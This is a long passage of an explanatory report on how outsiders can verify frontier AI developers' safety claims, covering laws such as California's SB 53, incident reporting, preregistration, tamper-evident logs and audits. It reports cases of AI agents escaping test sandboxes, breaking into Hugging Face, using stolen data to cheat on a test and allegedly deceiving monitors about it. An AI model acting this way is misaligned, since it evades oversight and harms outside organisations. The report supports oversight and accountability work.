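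Finally, a developer that lies about safety may lose customers who find out, and prosecutors may treat the lie as a deceptive business practice. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

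The same lawsuit contains some of the strongest evidence against leaving disclosure to the company's discretion. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation. These are allegations, but if the figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed no more than a third of the incidents it acknowledged when the state investigated, which supports the case for backing reporting with law.

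### Models that outsiders cannot try

Developers use some of their most capable models inside the company, for example to write code for training new models or to generate training data. Customers cannot catch a false report about a model they have never used.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026) argues that developers "face only weak incentives to mislead" about models they deploy internally. California requires developers to publish how they assess and manage the risks of internal use. These reports form a written record that regulators can use if the claims later prove incomplete or false.

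The paper also acknowledges that such reports are hard to verify. Outsiders without access to the internal models and the systems around them can confirm little beyond what the developer chooses to reveal, and the developer could understate the risks. Pressure to publish could also discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely.

That concession weakens the argument a good deal. A written record raises *F*, the penalty for a discovered lie, but has little effect on *d*, the chance of discovery. A company has little incentive to mislead only if it expects the truth to come out, and *d* is probably lowest for internal models.

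Outsiders can raise that chance when a developer gives them access. The paper mentions that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic had written an honest report before his visit, it would have left them out.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California was the first American state to pass a law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

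Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly called the new one a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Legislators observed in the text that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law turns that voluntary practice into a set of duties:

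| Duty of a large frontier developer | Who receives the information | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The public | Its risk thresholds and safeguards |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Which risk assessments its framework calls for |
| Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services | How to assess the risk |
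| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services | Whether, in its own view, an event qualifies |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors and the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. A transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains all this.

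Developers may black out trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the redacted one.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's "very low" risk rating in June, which it gave before it knew about the break-ins, looks like the kind of sincere mistake this exception protects.

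The word "misleading" could also cover some selective disclosure, such as a summary that mentions only the reassuring results of a bioweapons test. But the ban applies only to catastrophic risk. If a developer invented its HealthBench score, a hospital would have to rely on other laws, such as the one used in Bonta's lawsuit.

### What a $1 million fine can deter

A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest of them takes in more than the maximum fine for one violation every 18 hours.

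Take a hypothetical developer whose test shows that a safeguard does not work. Fixing it would delay a release by a month, and releasing on time with a false report would bring in an extra $50 million. Truth-telling pays when *d* × *F* > *G*. Even if detection is certain, a single fine gives

1 × $1 million = $1 million,

which is far below $50 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is only $100,000. The total penalty would then have to exceed $500 million, so lost customers, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation would have to supply at least $499 million of it.

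The cost of delay varies but can be substantial. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

SB 53 limits the fine per violation, so fines can add up, but the law does not define how to count violations. A court might treat a false sentence repeated in five documents as one violation or five. For expected fines to exceed the $50 million gain in the example, there would have to be more than 50 violations if detection were certain, and more than 500 if the chance of detection were 10%.

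Taking away the profit would do more than a small fine. In its Unfair Competition Law case against OpenAI, California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and also the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. If a developer that is caught loses both its gain and a fine, the condition becomes

*d* × (*G* + *F*) > *G*.

A developer that keeps its profit only when it escapes detection can still expect to come out ahead unless the fine is large or detection is very likely. With a $50 million gain and a $1 million fine, the chance of detection must be above 98% for the developer to expect a loss. At a 50% chance, the fine would have to exceed $50 million.

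The calculation leaves out people who obey the law because it is the law. A company's lawyers may refuse to approve a false statement however small the fine, and its executives may not want a court to find that they lied about catastrophic risk. With fines capped at $1 million, the law relies heavily on those motives. A fine that small deters carelessness, such as publishing a required document late, better than it deters hiding a result worth tens of millions of dollars.

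### Employees who report their employer

An employee who knows about a concealed result can change the odds. Suppose that ten people know, and that each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If legal protection raised each person's chance to 10%, the combined chance would rise to about 65%, and the penalty needed to offset a $50 million gain would fall from about $125 million to about $77 million.

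SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act, and from punishing them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has broken the law. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they have done about it.

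SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, so "illusion" is too strong. The gap matters most when something is dangerous but legal, because an engineer on another team who reported it might have no protection, while a safety specialist could report it under SB 53.

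The new protections also do not cover contractors or former employees, although both may know a lot about a developer's tests. In November 2026 a state panel recommended covering both groups, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Reporting duties in New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that they must also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

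If Anthropic's three incidents had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on about 27 July, three days before Anthropic published its findings, and California's 15-day deadline on about 8 August. The shorter deadline gives officials a chance to act during an incident, but the first report will contain more guesses. California's SB 53 lets developers amend their reports, and it requires them to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

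The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to tell companies that build on the models what the models can and cannot do. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. For the most capable models, developers that follow the Code must report to the EU's AI Office on how they have used the models and expect to use them, including to build, oversee or test other models. They must also document who is responsible for managing risks, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on their severity.

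Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies exactly what a developer should reveal about internal use. One company could describe its oversight by stating what share of changes to its training code a human expert reviews, which the regulator could check. Another could write only that it has "appropriate oversight", which would give the regulator nothing to check.

Much of this information will never reach the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from California's public-records law. The public gets only an annual summary that names no company. Secrecy makes it easier for a developer to admit a weakness, but a hospital or an insurer then cannot tell which developer had the problem. Arnold and Llerena point out that governments can benefit from one another's reports, since the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with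 countries that have suitable agreements.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
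- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

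The first three categories require actual harm. This keeps the number of reports small and gives companies a fairly clear test, which suited a law whose supporters had to overcome industry opposition and persuade a governor who had vetoed the previous bill. But if a spy copied a developer's most capable model, the theft category would not apply unless somebody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that a law triggered mainly by deaths or enormous damage gives the government little information it would not get anyway. They would require developers to report theft and loss of control even when no harm results.

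### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face breach, so only the fourth category could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states without qualification that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reported that California officials also considered the breach below the threshold.

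Arnold and Llerena were less certain and found reason to doubt each element of the category. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to cheat on its test. This might count as deceiving OpenAI, or it might only show that the models used every means available. The test measured hacking skills in a closed environment, and as far as was known, OpenAI had not designed it to produce deception or an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach caused no injury and limited financial loss.

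The text of the law supports their reading of the exclusion over KQED's. The exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and not every safety test. The remaining question is whether the incident shows a "materially" increased catastrophic risk. An autonomous break-in at another company is some evidence that a model could do worse, but so is almost any improvement in hacking ability, and it is not obvious how much added risk counts as material.

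Facts that emerged after Arnold and Llerena's July article may have strengthened the case that there was deception. The state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". A developer has to settle such questions before deciding whether to report, even though reports are meant to help officials answer them. Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

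A report would not have settled much either. SB 53 requires a report to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary account in August was far more detailed than the law requires. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to demand more details, and warn that a duty triggered by risk assessments will tempt companies to skip assessments unless the law also requires a minimum.

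Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong and had worked with Newsom to write a meaningful bill the governor would sign. He added that the work was not finished.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI publicly asked California to close part of the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents involving conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

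That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach. It probably would not cover the agents' takeover of the German wiki, because the wiki accepted edits from its users and the agents had no security controls to bypass. OpenAI had not yet told the public about the wiki when it made the proposal.

With this request, OpenAI changed its position, though accounts differ on how much. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and The Next Web reports that the company did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented regulation without naming SB 53, and calls the shift a change of emphasis.

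OpenAI could also gain from tougher rules. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of monitoring could form a "moat" protecting established firms from smaller competitors, though he thought the rules might still be necessary. This protection would be limited if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, since a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt.

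The request came too late for the legislative session, which ended on 31 August, and no such amendment appears to have passed. Newsom signed two bills on independent auditors in September and ordered state agencies to develop further safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations that followed on 18 November go beyond OpenAI's request. They would widen incident reporting, cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let the state set its own safety standards.

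None of this is binding without legislation. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### When a company interprets its own promise

A dispute in February 2026 tested a different part of SB 53, the requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework.

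The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had then broken its promise. The framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

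OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

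The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global tests of autonomous work. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's weakest point is measurement. It has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests that it believed were good enough. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the evidence and judged it sufficient. Each decision may have been honest, but each also favoured releasing the model on time. OpenAI published its explanation when it released the model.

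SB 53 limits a company's freedom to interpret its own promises. Its good-faith exception covers false or misleading statements, but not a failure to follow the framework. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it matters whether OpenAI's "clarification" changed the rule or only explained it.

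A private group cannot bring that question to court, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. His office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the current version and tells the truth about it.

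Because developers have that freedom, the risk of a fine for breaking a promise gives them a reason to promise less or to write more vaguely. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. The finding does not show that SB 53 was the cause, since competition gives companies the same incentive. If OpenAI had written the autonomy condition plainly into its framework before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, there would have been less to argue about, but everyone would still have had to take its word that the model was not autonomous enough to need the safeguards.

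## Records kept outside the developer's control

OpenAI published its interpretation of the autonomy rule along with the model that the rule might have delayed. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had settled on that interpretation before it saw the test results. If it had filed the interpretation and its test plan with an outside body beforehand, they could have checked the filing date.

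A shared record can also make gaps visible. Anthropic's September system card does not look incomplete without a HealthAdminBench score, but a register that listed the test would have a blank entry. If every developer has to report results on the same tests, a hospital can compare companies that would otherwise each have picked their own.

How well a record does these things, and how a developer could game it, depends largely on who controls the entries.

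| Record | Who writes it | Who can read it | How errors get corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of models | The developer | A government body, with a short extract for the public | The developer updates its entry |
| Advance registration of tests | Whoever plans to run the test | Anyone, once the plan is public | The tester reports any departure from the plan |
| Incident database | Developers, the public, or software working from news stories | Officials only or anyone, depending on the database | The person who filed the report amends it, or an editor does |
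| Tamper-evident log | Software run by the developer or a host | Auditors and anyone else with permission | A new entry corrects the old one, which stays in place |

### Registers of models

Governments keep registers of companies, medicines and chemicals. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that governments also keep registers of frontier models. A developer would enter each model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security, any evaluation results, and how the developer monitors it after release. Most of this would stay confidential, but buyers could check whether a model was on the register.

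The proposal relies on those buyers for much of its enforcement. Businesses would be allowed to use only registered models, much as American pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. Developers that failed to register would also be fined a percentage of their annual revenue. At 1%, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $500 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

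McKernon and colleagues would not require developers to run any particular test, because they thought in 2024 that safety evaluations were still too immature. Developers would only have to share the tests they did run. That creates the problem in Dye's model, where a developer that expects a bad result is better off not testing.

A developer could also keep a model just below the size that requires registration, or describe it vaguely. The proposal lets developers save work by grouping models into families and keeping full details only for the most capable ones. The "too friendly" update that led patients to play down their pain might therefore never get its own entry.

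Existing registers are narrower. New York City set one up in 2019 for algorithms its own agencies use. China's, announced in 2021, collects basic details and a self-assessment from companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion. The EU's AI Act provides for a register of high-risk systems, which McKernon and colleagues describe as mainly a contact directory. In the United States, a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to notify the government of very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

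### Registering tests in advance

In preregistration, a researcher files a dated plan before running a test. The plan states what the test will measure, which model and settings it will use, and how the results will be scored, so readers can compare the published result with the plan. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study preregistered 29 of its choices and found that the scoring method alone could create an apparent effect on safety or reverse it.

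AI makes it unusually easy to keep trying until something works. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can vary the model, the prompt and the settings at almost no cost. Suppose that each combination has an independent 5% chance of producing a false finding. A researcher who tries 11 combinations then has a

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

chance of getting at least one. The paper proposes a template in which researchers commit to exact prompts and settings and disclose any pilot tests. They may still explore afterwards, as long as they label the results as exploratory.

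*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how to make such a plan hard to cheat on by committing to test models that do not yet exist, which researchers cannot try out beforehand. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they filed a fixed protocol, including rules for which future models would count. They then tested six models that companies released later, treating the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test.

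A developer has its model months before anyone else, so it could run a bioweapons test in private, see a reassuring score and only then file a plan to run the test. An outside body could prevent this by keeping the test questions secret until the developer had filed. A developer could also file 27 plans and publish one result, but the other 26 plans would remain on the register without results, and a reader who checked would know to discount the published score.

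*Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists reported that registration caused stress and lengthened projects, though they recommended it overall. The paper favours making registration compulsory for AI research, which would need the agreement of journals and conferences that do not currently require it. The Evaluation Cards checklist from Reuel and colleagues is milder, with an item on whether a public, time-stamped plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

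### What happened when heart trials were registered

Medicine has much more experience with registration. A heart-drug trial may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of arteries. If the researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they can pick whichever improved. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers declare the main outcome in advance.

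Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

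The later trials' other results support registration as the explanation. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, which is close to the old rate.

The comparison cannot show that registration caused the difference, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, because other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin did find some rival explanations unlikely. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%.

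Another reason for caution is that 12 of the 25 later trials on the list received their first funding before 1997, so those researchers could hardly have used the register when they began. Registering before publication may still have limited what they could claim, but it protects less well than registering before the first patient enrols. Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would be a better test.

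The precedent is also weaker for AI because a developer can repeat many tests overnight, while nobody can do a practice run in secret of a heart trial that takes years and costs more than $500,000 a year. Registration would probably reduce selective reporting by developers, but by less than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests, unless somebody else controls access to the test.

### Incident databases

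Preregistration helps only with failures that someone thought to test for. Incident databases collect failures that happened anyway.

California's reporting portal is the most important for frontier developers because the law requires them to use it. The state's Office of Emergency Services runs the portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers and members of the public can file reports in confidence. Under the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It can send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

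The office must produce its first annual report on these incidents on 1 January 2027. CalMatters (2025) noted that the report will be anonymised, so state officials will be able to compare companies but hospitals and insurers will not. The report will also cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so an unopened warning from the public would not appear in it.

The first report may be short because the legal definition of a critical safety incident excludes most events without injuries. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported.

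A developer could game the California system by deciding that an event does not qualify, or by describing it so briefly that officials miss its importance. It has less control over public databases. The AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI helped to found, accepts reports from the public and lets anyone read them. By 2024 it held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024). It did not track near misses and would usually have excluded a failure inside a developer's own test environment.

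The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that links news articles to each incident. Its entry on Anthropic's break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, has an AI-generated summary and labels, which the OECD warns do not represent its official views. The summary attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments and omits the models' willingness to take harmful actions, which Anthropic had acknowledged by the end of August. A monitor that depends on news coverage can repeat a company's preferred explanation and will miss anything journalists haven't heard about.

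Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a database even when developers honestly report every incident they find. Suppose that one developer's models cause 40 incidents and it finds half of them, while another's cause 100 and it finds a tenth. The first developer files 20 reports and the second files 10, so the second looks twice as safe even though its models cause more incidents and it misses more of them. Requiring developers to report how many test runs they searched would make these counts easier to interpret. Anthropic reported searching 141,006.

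### Warning other developers

Anthropic publicly reported its three incidents about six days after discovering them. In the meantime, a private channel between developers could have let it warn other companies that used Irregular, the evaluator whose test environment was at fault.

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed a reporting channel through which developers would tell government bodies about the models they were training and how they were using them. Developers would share information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards with government, other participating developers and independent experts. Developers would receive information only if they contributed, which would give them a reason to join.

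Competitors would see reports with the company's name removed, while trusted officials would see the full version. An incident report would describe the dangerous behaviour without revealing the model's design or training methods. The proposal suggests that companies pay a deposit, returned in stages if they take part in good faith, to discourage them from joining without contributing anything useful. It also suggests legal protection for companies that report, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting if a government makes the scheme compulsory.

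Three of the ten writers did this work at Google DeepMind, which is some evidence that people inside a developer considered the scheme workable. Their involvement may also help explain why so little of the information would reach the public. Another writer, Gillian Hadfield, co-wrote the register proposal and the *Fortune* article on the summer's incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists her among the experts who advised on the state's November recommendations. Support for outside records is therefore less independent than the number of documents suggests.

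Aviation has run a similar system for half a century. In December 1974, after a misunderstanding about when it could descend, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn other airlines.

In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons. People also have a reason to report, because the FAA will generally not penalize an unintentional violation reported within ten days, although this does not apply to crimes or accidents.

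Reporting to aviation's system is voluntary, so the reports cannot show how often a mistake happens. Some people may also report mainly because they expect the FAA to find out. More importantly, aviation's system protects individuals, whereas most proposals for AI have companies report on themselves. Waiving the penalty entirely for companies that report would weaken their reason to prevent incidents. Kaplow and Shavell's proposal avoids this problem by reducing the penalty instead.

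### Logs that reveal tampering

An incident report is usually a summary written afterwards, so investigators also need the underlying records. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a health system whose AI assistant drafts doctors' notes. Months later, staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results. To find out whether the assistant contributed, they need to know which version was running, what instructions it had and who approved its wider use. A system card would not contain this information because it describes a model only at release. Ojewale and colleagues propose a continuous log of technical changes and the decisions behind them.

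A developer that keeps its own log could rewrite it, so programmers use a method called hash chaining to expose changes. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character of the text produces a different code. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code. For the first entry, the software uses a fixed starting word, such as "GENESIS", in place of a previous code.

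Suppose a developer runs a medical test three times. The codes below are made up and shortened. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces codes of 64 characters.

| Entry | Calculated from | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First run, score 61 | GENESIS + entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2. Second run, score 66 | 7c1e + entry 2 | a402 |
| 3. Third run, score 58 | a402 + entry 3 | 19df |

If someone later changes the 61 to 65, entry 1 will no longer produce the code 7c1e. Correcting that code would break entry 2, and correcting entry 2 would break entry 3. Deleting the second run would also break the chain, because the code for entry 3 depends on a402. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tampered with a log of this kind in 2,000 randomised trials, and the check caught every change. The protection added only tens of microseconds per entry.

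A developer could still get round this by changing the first score and recalculating all three codes, or by deleting the third run, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Both methods fail if someone outside the company already holds the final code, 19df. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), which describes memory software for AI agents, stores the latest code and the length of the chain in a separate file. The paper describes this as "not a remote trust anchor", because the file is on the same machine as the log. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a trusted timestamp so that the developer cannot backdate a rewritten version.

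Even a perfectly protected log can be false. Hash chaining exposes later changes, but if the developer's software recorded 66 when the model scored 61, the chain would preserve the 66. A run that the developer never logged would leave no gap in the chain. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who breaks into a training system and plants a hidden weakness in a model, which would still have valid records.

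Developers will find it harder to falsify a record that someone else creates. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains a model using the data and settings a developer submits, then records a hash of each resulting file, which is a code calculated from the file's contents. Anyone who later receives a file can calculate its hash and compare it with the record. A similar platform for evaluations could show that the version a developer tested was the version it sold, but it would not reveal tests the developer ran elsewhere.

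### Secrecy, silence and unread files

Developers object that outside records could expose trade secrets. Hash chaining partly addresses this, because a regulator can hold a log's final hash each day without seeing the log. In a dispute, the developer has to produce a log that matches the hash. Confidential registers also protect secrets, but they rule out the comparisons that would help customers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish which tests a developer ran and when, and keep the dangerous or commercially valuable details confidential.

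A central file of every developer's weaknesses would also attract spies and criminals. Kolt and colleagues recommend sharing sensitive information only with bodies that can protect it, and sending some of it to specialist agencies instead of putting everything in one place. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to let only staff with a specific need see reports on internal use. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it, which is a good reason to collect only what officials will use.

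Under-reporting is harder to fix. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that organisations share summaries of what their monitoring uncovers. A database that accepts reports from several parties can help. Hugging Face could have reported its break-in even if OpenAI had stayed silent, and officials would have had a reason to ask which developer had not reported. But a database would not have exposed Anthropic's incidents unless the company had searched its logs.

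Finally, the records may go unread. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what happens after a company files an incident report in California. The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues treats how to sort incoming reports as one of the main decisions the state still has to make. An unread report can still serve as evidence later, but it will do little to deter a developer that expects nobody with access to both the report and the company's own logs to compare them.

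## How an independent audit of a frontier developer works

An auditor compares a developer's reports with the developer's own logs. Accountants have done similar work on company finances since the 19th century. The practice is new in AI, and most outside assessments fall well short of a full audit.

### From verifiable claims to a proposal for audits

The idea took shape at a workshop in April 2019, which led a year later to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, was one of its five main writers. By then AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and his co-writers wanted developers to make *verifiable claims*, which are falsifiable statements that people can check against evidence. A developer that says "our filter blocks 99% of the requests in this test set" is making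 a verifiable claim, unlike one that says "we take misuse seriously".

The group recommended that a task force study how to conduct and fund audits, but it did not yet have a design for them. It also wanted chip makers and researchers to develop security features for AI hardware, and at least one laboratory to measure a project's use of computing power in great detail.

According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues set out the missing design for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of the contributors work for organisations that could carry out audits or gain from them, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting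 Company, which also helps to fund AVERI.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why a developer's own tests are not enough. The people who built a model may share blind spots, and a company in a hurry to release may press its safety staff to narrow a test or approve the model early. An outsider can help with both problems.

In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues use the history of other industries to argue for outside assessment, under the slogan "trust but verify". In consumer products and energy, they found benefits in rules that drew on companies' expertise but also gave others the means to verify the companies' safety claims. They want legal protection for outside evaluators, who can otherwise be penalized for testing models. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that developers' terms of service could lead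 to the suspension of researchers who probed a model for faults. Bommasani and colleagues also concede that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so an outside assessor must use many of the same weak tools as the developer.

### One audit from start to finish

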